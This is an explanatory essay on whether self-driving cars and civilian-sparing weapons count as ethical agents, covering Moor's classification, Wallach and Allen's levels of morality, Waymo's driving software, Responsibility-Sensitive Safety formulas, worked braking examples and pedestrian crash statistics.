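# Self-driving cars and armed drones programmed to avoid harming civilians: does it count as ethical behaviour?

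## What could it mean to say that a car or a drone behaves ethically?

Machine ethics is the study of whether machines can behave morally and how engineers might build machines that do. Some of its most practical questions concern machines that can kill people but carry software meant to prevent it. For example, a driverless car might detect a child running into the road in front of it and brake to a stop. A guided missile approaching a building that a commander has targeted might use its camera to detect a red cross on the roof and break off the attack.

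Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but the missile is a proposal. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, asked why weapons with advanced seekers (the sensors that steer a missile to its target) could not also recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort a strike that a person had ordered. They claimed that a machine can already carry out "value-laden decisions" that its designers have written into its code, though they did not think that anyone could hold such a weapon morally responsible for what it did, at least in the near term.

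A harmless record is not enough for a machine to deserve moral credit. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Moral Machines* pointed out that a lift faces no dilemmas about whom to run over, because its enclosed vertical track physically excludes them. Nobody gives a lift moral credit for this. The car and the missile do more than a lift, since each changes what it is doing in response to a person or a protected sign. But a thermostat also responds to its surroundings, so responding to them does not seem to be enough either.

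If the car had failed to detect the child, people would look for the fault in the company and its engineers. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, compared a system that causes harm through ignorance with a toaster that catches fire. Neither may be blameworthy, though the designers might be. If nobody can blame the car for hitting the child, it is hard to see why anyone should praise it for stopping. Allen and colleagues argued that because blamelessness doesn't help the people a complicated machine might hurt, engineers should find ways to make machines act as if they were moral agents. They also thought engineers should put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, which is harder to do now that the cars are on the road.

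### The machines and the rules they have to match

"Self-driving" and "drone" both cover a wide range of automation. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped city in fair weather, with no human driver watching. An emergency brake that cuts in while a person drives is not such a system. Many armed drones are aircraft that a pilot flies from a distance, and a human decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines the term in much the same way. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI also put decision-support systems in a separate category. This software proposes or ranks targets for people,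 who then decide whether to attack.

These differences affect who spares the civilians. If software ranks a house as a target and an officer removes it from the list because a family lives there, the officer is the one showing restraint. Once an autonomous weapon is active, nobody is in a position to remove a target. The missile with the red-cross detector falls somewhere between these cases, because a person picked the target and the only decision left to the machine is whether to call off the attack.

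Definitions of "autonomous" also differ. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, Enemark compared the American and ICRC definitions, which are based on selecting and engaging targets without further intervention, with a stricter one that the British government has used, which requires an autonomous system to be capable of understanding. On the British definition, a weapon that merely matches camera images against a stored target profile would not be autonomous. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote in a paper for the United Nations disarmament office that in his field autonomy simply involves delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance. The car and the weapon are both autonomous in this sense, which does not imply that either has free will.

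A self-driving car should hit nobody, which is easy to state but not to achieve. A weapon has to comply with the rules of war, which, as the ICRC stresses, apply to any use of force, with or without AI. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. The rule also protects some soldiers. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, considered it a basic requirement of distinction that combatants not fire on enemy units that have clearly shown a wish to surrender. The legal term for people out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture is *hors de combat*.

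An attack on a legitimate target can be proportionate even if it may kill bystanders, but the civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians: checking what the target is, choosing the means that endanger the fewest people, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the law protects the target.

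A missile that turns away when it detects a red cross on a roof does mechanically what the rule of precaution requires of the people who launched it. Proportionality is harder to automate because a camera can't assess it by detecting a symbol. Somebody has to weigh the likely number of civilian deaths against the military value of destroying a bridge, for example.

All of these rules are addressed to people. The ICRC holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Strictly speaking, then, a missile can neither obey nor break the law of war, but its behaviour can match the law. Compliance in this thin sense means behaviour that matches a moral or legal rule, whatever produces the match.

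### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Discussions of whether compliance in the thin sense is already ethical behaviour often start from a classification by the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor sorted agents by the role ethics plays in what they do.

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. This includes every car and every bomb. Moor's examples are a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time, and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as jockeys.

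An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Aircraft have devices that warn the pilot when the ground or another plane is too close. Cash machines check that the account holds enough money, pay out the right amount and often limit daily withdrawals. Moor described these as designed reflexes and spoke of a "built-in virtue". He also allowed for built-in vice. A computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam, for example, is an implicit unethical agent.

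An explicit ethical agent represents ethical information and uses it to work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to take his main example from fiction, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids injuring a human being. More realistically, he hoped for a machine that could distribute aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and decide whom to help first more competently and fairly than the human relief effort had.

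Full ethical agents make ethical judgements and also have consciousness, intentions and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

The braking car and the missile, as described so far, are implicit ethical agents. Somebody decided that children and hospitals matter, but the machine itself contains only a detector and a response. Moor thought engineers should aim higher than this, and he cited drones operating near civilians as one reason why robot ethics could not be avoided. He considered full ethical agency too ambitious for now and wanted researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents.

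He valued them because an explicit agent can act *from* ethics, and not merely *according to* ethics, a contrast that echoes Kant's between acting from duty and acting in conformity with it. A cash machine that pays out the correct sum acts according to honesty, but honesty plays no part in the process, and the machine would pay out the wrong sum just as smoothly if someone had programmed it that way. In an explicit agent, a representation of what is owed to whom would help determine the result of the computation.

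Moor denied that this takes consciousness or free will. A chess program has neither, and it plays good chess because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. He saw no reason to require more for ethics. He proposed judging a machine's competence by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers. He added that even if a machine were competent, people might have good reason to keep certain decisions for themselves. His argument relies heavily on the comparison with chess, which is open to challenge. A chess move is strong whoever or whatever makes it, but the two sides disagree about whether a good deed is good regardless of what went on in the agent.

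It is also somewhat unclear how much Moor meant by "from". *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), an earlier version of the same argument, says that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree. Both remarks are important, though neither appears in the 2009 text. If acting as if one had principles is enough, then acting from ethics seems to be a way of describing behaviour from outside. That would fit Moor's use of the "intentional stance", Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a complicated system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A passenger may find it useful to think that the car has slowed down because it is worried about children behind the parked vans, but that doesn't show what is in the software.

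The difference between reflex and reasoning is also a matter of degree, which makes a clean answer difficult. Suppose engineers give the missile a longer list of protected signs, then rules about which sign takes priority, then a way of checking a planned attack against encoded law, as Arkin's "ethical governor" does. It is hard to say at which step the reflex becomes reasoning. The classification nevertheless remains in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, asked whether it is still useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

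### Operational and functional morality

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen address the same question in different terms, with levels that rise from operational morality through functional morality to full moral agency. A machine has operational morality when its designers can predict the situations it will meet and program a suitable response to each. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* explains that a system needs functional morality once engineers can no longer tell how it will behave with new inputs. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach writes that any machine likely to meet circumstances its designers did not anticipate needs some way to evaluate courses of action explicitly.

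Operational morality corresponds roughly to Moor's implicit agents and functional morality to his explicit ones. In a later talk for the Carnegie Council, Wallach described functional morality as explicit moral decision-making. But in the same talk he gave the camel jockeys as the classic example of an implicit agent, whereas Moor had classed them as ethical-impact agents.

The mismatch is bigger for cars. Moor classifies a machine by what it represents, while Wallach and Allen start from what its designers can foresee, and the two tests can give different results for a car on a city street. Engineers cannot list every way a child might enter a road, so an automated driving system works beyond the point at which, on Wallach and Allen's account, operational morality is enough. Yet the system might represent only objects, speeds and distances, not harm or duty, which would make it an implicit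 agent by Moor's test. The narrow missile is easier to classify because its designers foresaw one situation and programmed one response.

Wallach handles such cases by measuring two things separately. Yale Scientific described them as autonomy (what a technology has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (which inputs it can use in making decisions). A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the power to turn on a furnace. By these measures, a driverless car has a great deal of autonomy, but its ethical sensitivity may be limited to detecting where people are.

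Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that a system designed to minimise harm must be "cognizant" of the harmful consequences it might have. In a passage from their later book that *Machine Ethics*, a paper on the design and governance of such systems, quotes, Wallach and Allen put the word in inverted commas and conceded that such mental terms might apply to machines only metaphorically. The concession is sensible, but a sceptic will say that if the car is aware of the child only metaphorically, it is also considerate only metaphorically.

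### Compliance as a definition

Some researchers would find this question straightforward. When Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, asked Arkin to define an ethical robot, he described one that can comply with human ethical and social norms, which are set in some cases by international law and in others by national or local law. He added that it should behave naturally around people and adhere to the same principles as an ethical person. His definition does not require understanding, feeling or motive. By this standard, a car that reliably brakes for children and a missile that reliably spares hospitals are both ethical as far as those norms go, and the only remaining question is how reliable they are.

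The definition is useful because it gives engineers something they can build and test. In the military case, it also spares them from choosing between moral theories. According to the review of *Moral Machines*, Arkin can bypass those theories, and the controversies around them, by relying on rules of war to which states have already agreed. But such a robot is only as ethical as the norms people give it, so one that complied perfectly with an unjust local law would be no better than that law.

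A more basic complaint is that Arkin has defined a law-abiding robot and called it an ethical one. His critics could accept every fact about how the car behaves and still decline to call it ethical. For weapons at least, this disagreement has consequences beyond vocabulary. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* sets out the argument that ethical and legal responsibility for using force cannot pass to a machine, and that delegating the decision to one undermines the dignity of the people attacked, including combatants. Anyone persuaded by that argument will object to an autonomous weapon even if it never makes a mistake.

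The same review suggested a modest middle position between the two camps. People already have moral relations with lesser agents such as dogs. Owners can trust their dogs to follow some rules under some temptations, but remain responsible for them. A well-trained dog that lets a toddler pull its ears earns a sort of credit. Whether a car is more like the dog or the cash machine depends on what happens inside it.

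### Sparing everyone and sparing some

Cars and weapons raise the same philosophical question, but they have different tasks. A car should harm nobody, so it does not need to distinguish a nurse from a soldier, or to detect people's intentions except to predict where they will walk. It can also err on the side of caution. If it mistakes a post box for a child, the result is usually a few seconds' delay and an annoyed passenger, though braking hard unnecessarily has its own risks.

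A weapon cannot be that cautious, because if it treated every human shape as protected, it would never fire at anyone. It must distinguish the people it may kill from those it may not. Critics doubt that machines can do this reliably. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* divides their worry into two parts, telling combatants from noncombatants and telling combatants who are fair targets from those who are hors de combat, or out of the fight. The paper rejects the critics' conclusion, partly because reliability is not a simple measure. The weapon must also keep reassessing people, because a rifleman who is a lawful target is protected a minute later if he has dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

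Recognising a red cross on a roof is about the easiest version of this task, because people designed the sign to be recognised. The First Geneva Convention adopted it in 1864 to protect wounded soldiers, and *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) proposes a successor that sensors could detect across several frequencies. Most civilians carry no emblem, so a weapon can spare them only on the basis of how they look and what they are doing.

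The difference affects moral credit as well. When the car stops for the child, its restraint serves its purpose, which is to carry someone safely from one place to another. Restraint in a weapon is an exception to the machine's purpose of killing, and a weapon that kept every rule of war would still kill people. Before calling either of them ethical, one needs to know how engineers produce the restraint, how well it works on real streets and in real wars, and whether, when it works, it is moral reasoning of some kind or only compliance with rules that people chose.

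## How does a self-driving car avoid hitting a pedestrian?

Suppose a woman walks out between two parked cars in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi has a second or two to detect her, classify her as a person, predict where she will walk, choose a path that misses her and brake. Engineers wrote explicit rules for some of this and trained models on driving data to do the rest, so nobody could point to the line of code that makes the taxi stop for her.

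Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has described its system in some detail in its posts. Because these are partly publicity, they are better evidence of what the system's parts do than of how well those parts work.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Waymo's cars carry lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser pulses. Cameras pick up street signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough. People chose these sensors and also gave the software a detailed map of the street to use as one more input, so that its computing power can go to whatever is new, such as the woman.

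Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the next step, in which a neural network called a "sensor fusion encoder" combines the three streams of data over time. It outputs a list of labelled objects, along with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that summarise the scene for later parts of the system. Engineers choose "pedestrian" as one of the labels, but they don't define it. The network learns from examples which patterns in the sensor data go with the label. The embeddings may also carry information that has no label, such as the angle of the woman's shoulders.

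Developers used to build separate modules for jobs such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Waymo now prefers a few large models, because they learn what is relevant from "the data, rather than brittle human priors". If the taxi slows down for people looking at their phones near the kerb, quite possibly nobody at the company decided that phones matter.

Another network, the "world decoder", predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, which are planned paths with a speed at each point. The woman might keep crossing, stop when she notices the taxi, or step back. Her choice can't be worked out from the laws of physics, so the network has to predict it from how people have behaved in similar scenes.

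Waymo also uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. The model is too slow to control the car in real time and only supplies hints, so it would do little to protect someone who steps out a few metres away.

The preference for trajectories that miss the woman comes largely from training. Waymo uses reinforcement learning, in which the driving software acts in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Waymo (2026) reports that the software has practised over billions of miles in virtual worlds. A separate model, the "critic", flags poor behaviour in simulated and real drives, including breaches of traffic law and uncomfortable braking, and the company uses these findings to improve the next version. Waymo then uses large "teacher" models to train smaller ones that can run in the car. The car's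 resulting caution around pedestrians is spread over a huge number of numerical weights, none of which is a rule about pedestrians, although people decided what to reward and penalise.

Before the car acts on a trajectory, an independent validation layer checks it against traffic law and hard limits based on physics. The layer blocks any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This is the closest thing in Waymo's design to a written prohibition on hitting people, but it isn't purely a set of written rules, since Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says that it uses techniques like reinforcement learning. The limits also apply only to what the system has detected, so a trajectory straight through the woman breaks none of them if no part of the system registers her.

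In the last and most conventional step, software turns the approved trajectory into commands to the brakes and steering. Engineers write this software using control theory that long predates driverless cars.

Some of Waymo's competitors rely on a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this introduces risks, because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo is not a neutral judge, since it has spent more than fifteen years on the alternative. But a pure end-to-end car would contain no written rule about pedestrians. Any tendency to avoid them would come from its training, and its makers could only find out how strong that tendency was by testing the car.

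### Weighted costs and hard constraints

When engineers write the priorities themselves, they have two main methods. They can use a weighted cost, which is a penalty that the planner adds to others and may accept if the alternatives score worse. They can also set a hard constraint, a condition that a planned action must meet regardless of any benefit from breaking it.

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explained the difference with a car that has to follow a path while steering smoothly. The planner picks the steering commands that make this total cost as small as possible:

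$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here *e(i)* is the car's predicted distance from the desired path at moment *i*, *δ(j)* is the steering angle at moment *j*, and *N* is the number of moments the planner looks ahead. An engineer picks the weights *C₁* and *C₂*. A larger *C₂* makes the car steer more gently but drift further from its path.

An engineer could add a third term that penalises passing close to pedestrians. The car would give the woman more room, but it would trade that room against a smooth ride, at a rate set by the weights. Gerdes and Thornton compared this trade-off to consequentialism, the family of ethical theories that judge an act by its results. They compared hard constraints to deontological (duty-based) ethics, in which some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results overall.

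Gerdes and Thornton gave two reasons for making collision avoidance a constraint instead of adding an enormous penalty for hitting someone to the same sum as everything else. First, when one penalty is vastly larger than the rest, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. Second, the sum obscures what the engineers mean. They think the car should avoid the collision however sharply it has to turn, not that a collision is a million times worse than a sharp turn. With a constraint, the planner considers only the paths that miss the woman, and uses comfort only to choose between them.

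But sometimes no path meets every constraint, and the car still has to act. Engineers often handle this with soft constraints, which work like hard ones when a path can meet them all and otherwise add a very large penalty for each violation. The car therefore follows its duties until they conflict, and then compares the penalties for breaking them. Engineers can rank the constraints by giving some violations larger penalties than others. Gerdes and Thornton proposed that a car should give the highest priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, followed by other vehicles and then other objects.

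The researchers thought that traffic laws should mostly be treated as costs to be weighed rather than as hard constraints, because people treat them that way. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the lane. With hard constraints on both edges of the lane, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, becoming an obstacle itself. With softer constraints, it can pull out and pass if nothing is coming the other way.

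Gerdes and Thornton deliberately wrote rules that forbid collisions and do not mention harm. A car that tried to minimise injury would need far more information about the people around it than its sensors can provide, and the results could be perverse. They cited Noah Goodall's example of a car that hits a motorcyclist wearing a helmet instead of one without, because the first is more likely to survive. To avoid collisions, the car only has to sort objects into a few categories, so it is probably an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

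The comparison with duty also has limits. Planners represent avoiding a pedestrian with the same kind of mathematical constraint as the car's turning circle and engine power. A person who keeps a promise could have broken it, but a planner with a hard constraint never compares keeping the constraint with breaking it. Gerdes and Thornton showed that engineers can give a machine rules with the *form* of duties, but they called it arguable whether a machine without free will can behave morally at all.

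Waymo's system seems to use both weighted costs and hard constraints. The rewards and penalties in training work like weighted costs, except that they shape the network in advance and the car does not add them up on the road. The limits in the validation layer work like hard constraints.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A constraint against collisions must define precisely how close is too close. The best-known attempt to do this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which three researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017.

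Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a proof of safety because they distrusted the other kinds of evidence. By their estimate, a company would need to drive about thirty billion miles to show statistically that its cars were a thousand times safer than human drivers, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software. They did not think simulation solved this, because a simulator that is accurate for one style of driving can be wrong for another. A new manoeuvre, for example, may confuse human drivers in a way nobody modelled. This is a fair worry about any developer that relies on virtual miles. Waymo's simulated traffic reacts to the car, which helps, but the company itself says that nothing replaces driving on real roads with nobody at the wheel.

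No car can avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* a crash. It starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others, and turns it into five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

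For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked out the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\max}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

- $d_{\min}$ is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead.
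- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ (rho) is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- $a_{\max}$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the least braking that the rear car must then apply.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking by the front car that the rear car has to allow for.
- The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

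The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and acceleration, minimum braking and maximum braking are 2, 5 and 8 m/s². The safe gap is about 29 metres.

If the gap falls below this figure, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to start braking by at least $b_{\min}$ within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that begins this response as soon as the gap becomes unsafe will provably not hit the car in front, because the formula already allows for the worst the front car may do and the slowest permitted reaction by the rear car.

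The proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$, and choosing that number means deciding how much risk is reasonable. If the rear car had to allow for unlimited braking, the last term would vanish and the safe gap in the example would grow from 29 to about 54 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. A lower $b_{\max}$ lets traffic flow but leaves more cases in which the guarantee fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

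RSS treats pedestrians in the same way, with different numbers. It assumes that someone standing in a residential street might start moving in any direction. With the paper's example values, the car must be able to stay out of a circle of half a metre around her. She also has priority on such a street. Cars have priority on a road with a pavement, where people do not normally run out, but they must still brake for anyone who enters the road at a safe distance.

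The woman between the parked cars is a harder problem because the sensors may not detect her until she steps out. RSS starts from the worst case, in which any hidden spot might contain something moving at any speed. A car that planned for this could hardly move, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues excluded situations they classed as unreasonable, and wrote that the car may assume a hidden person will not suddenly enter the road. Once she is in view, the ordinary rules apply and the car must brake. If it brakes and still hits her, it is not responsible under RSS.

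This result is uncomfortable in the case of a child behind a parked van, because children do run out from behind vans, and careful drivers slow down near a school for that reason. The model allows for this caution, since the speeds it treats as reasonable can vary by location. A regulator could require cars to expect running children outside a school, but someone would have to make that decision, because the requirement doesn't follow from the mathematics.

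*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translated the rules of RSS into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and observed that the RSS distinction between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used RSS as a case study for formal verification and testing. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), people also apply the rules to legal liability, safety metrics and standards.

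The same paper describes RSS as a safety net for a more complicated driving system. The complicated system drives while the car keeps a safe distance. When the gap becomes too small, a monitor switches control to a simple backup controller that carries out the proper response, then switches it back once the gap is comfortable again. Waymo's validation layer similarly sits behind a learned planner that nobody can fully inspect.

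The original aim of proving that a car is safe has not yet been met. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, left open how far RSS had got towards that goal. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof requires everyone on the road, not only the automated car, to keep to certain constraints, but children cannot be relied on to do so.

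### A child ten metres ahead

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the car's speed before anyone appears. A car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, when a child steps out 10 metres in front of it. The brakes can slow it by 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. A car that starts at speed *v*, waits for a delay *t* and then brakes at a rate *b* needs this distance to stop:

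$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

This is the RSS formula for a stationary object ahead, assuming the car doesn't accelerate during the delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels 2.2 metres before it starts braking. It then needs 8.8 metres to stop but has only 7.8 left, so it hits the child at about 14 km/h.

| Speed | Delay | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.2 s | 2.2 m | hits the child at about 14 km/h |
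| 40 km/h | 1.5 s | 16.7 m | hits the child at 40 km/h |
| 37 km/h | 0.2 s | 2.1 m | stops after 9.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | hits the child at about 34 km/h |
| 19 km/h | 1.5 s | 7.9 m | stops after 9.9 m |

A driver taken by surprise could plausibly need 1.5 seconds to react, and at 40 km/h would reach the child before touching the brakes. The self-driving car's faster reaction could easily save the child's life.

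If the automated car starts just 3 km/h slower, it avoids the collision altogether. This small change matters because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so it is still moving at a fair pace one metre before it would stop. Raising the starting speed from 40 to 50 km/h more than doubles the impact speed. A human driver who passed the parked cars at 19 km/h would have stopped in time, while the automated car at 40 km/h would not.

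However, caution slows the car down. If the child could step out 5 metres ahead, the automated car would have to stay at about 25 km/h to be sure of stopping, and at 2 metres it would have to stay below 15 km/h. A car that allowed for this next to every parked vehicle would drive slowly through most of the city. Some assumption about hidden people is unavoidable, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued, but people can dispute how cautious that assumption should be on a given street.

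A case much like this example happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

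According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both figures come from Waymo, and even if they are right, they only compare reactions once she was visible. They don't address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there.

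NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to a primary school at drop-off time with other children nearby. By the arithmetic above, a car that had started at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before it reached her. This is a rough estimate that assumes Waymo's speed figures are correct and ignores that a slower car would have been further back when she ran out. As of early September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

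According to Waymo, the car's emergency braking was very good. But much of what we would call care in a human driver happens earlier, when the driver slows down near a school even though the street looks empty. In an automated car, that caution depends on a policy about speed. The figure of 17 mph for that stretch of road may have come out of training, without anyone at Waymo typing it in. Even so, people chose the rewards and limits that produced it, and people decided that the car was ready to drive past a school.

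## How reliably do self-driving cars spare pedestrians?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance. It estimates that human drivers driving the same distance in the same places would have had 93 such crashes.

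That is one such crash every 39 million miles, compared with one every 3 million miles for human drivers. The analysis covers far more driverless travel than any other evidence on the subject, but it comes from the company that runs the cars, and the figure of 93 is an estimate that depends on several choices.

### Seven crashes against 93

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the result in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, using Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's *New Study*, its summary of the paper, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The mileage has since grown almost fivefold, and the pedestrian figure is now 93%. The journal's reviewers assessed the method and the older data, but the newer figures are Waymo's own updates.

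Seven is a small count, so luck could have affected it. If Waymo's cars drove the same distance again in the same way, they might easily have four such crashes or eleven. Standard statistics for rare events put the long-run average between about 3 and 14, which would make the true reduction between 84% and 97%, a large improvement even at the low end.

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, then make two adjustments that both affect the result.

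The first adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. The researchers therefore raise the figure for human drivers. Most of the effect remains without this adjustment. The expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% lower.

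The second adjustment is for location. Human drivers have far more injury crashes per mile in dense city centres than in quiet suburbs, and taxis spend much of their time in city centres. Waymo's researchers weight the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much the taxis drive there. They can't do the same for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the official mileage data are annual averages. Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison exists.

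A more interesting objection is that the human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the status quo, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a fair answer if the question is whether the taxis make a city safer, but it is less satisfying if the question is whether the car is as careful as a careful person, which is closer to what people mean when they praise a driver's conduct.

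Insurance data help a little. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall. They also had 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment, so the advantage does not come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones. But this comparison doesn't separate careful human drivers from the rest either.

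Quartz, summarising reporting by the Los Angeles Times, gave three other complaints from critics and analysts: the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, severe crashes are too rare to support firm conclusions, and too little of the research is independent. Waymo replies to the last complaint that anyone can download its crash lists and mileage and redo the calculation. Outsiders who do so still depend on the company for the mileage and for the first account of each crash. The restriction to mapped roads doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the humans in the benchmark drive in the same areas, but the result may not hold on other roads, such as icy country lanes.

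Independent researchers have mostly had less data to work with. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or driver-assistance systems with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. They found that the automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse when turning and much worse at dawn and dusk. Because the study used data on crashes and not on miles driven, it can show where automated vehicles are relatively weak but not how often they crash per mile. It also combined several companies' systems, so the weakness at dusk may not apply to Waymo.

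There is even less data from other operators. Cruise, once Waymo's main American rival, published favourable comparisons for its first million driverless miles, but it stopped running driverless taxis after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023. No other American operator has driven close to as far as Waymo without a person in the car. The 93% figure therefore applies only to one company's cars in five areas.

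The cars' caution around pedestrians may also shift some risk to other people. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into the back of an empty Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reported Waymo's explanation that the taxi had stopped for a pedestrian waiting to cross, but the drivers behind it said that it had stopped for no apparent reason. Police cited the driver who had been following too closely. In Waymo's national data, rear-end crashes that cause injury are 48% below the human benchmark, so people in other cars do not seem to be worse off overall, although the improvement is much smaller than for pedestrians.

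### How many miles would show that the cars avoid killing people?

Most of these crashes caused minor injuries. Deaths are much rarer, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare its fatality rate with that of human drivers.

Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, and the Waymo wasn't considered at fault in any of them. In two, human drivers ran into the back of empty Waymos, one standing in traffic and the other slowing to turn into a car park. The third killed a pedestrian in Dallas on the night of 7 August. According to Fox 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, police said the man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when a car hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. His death isn't counted in the data for the 271 million miles, which end in June and don't include Dallas.

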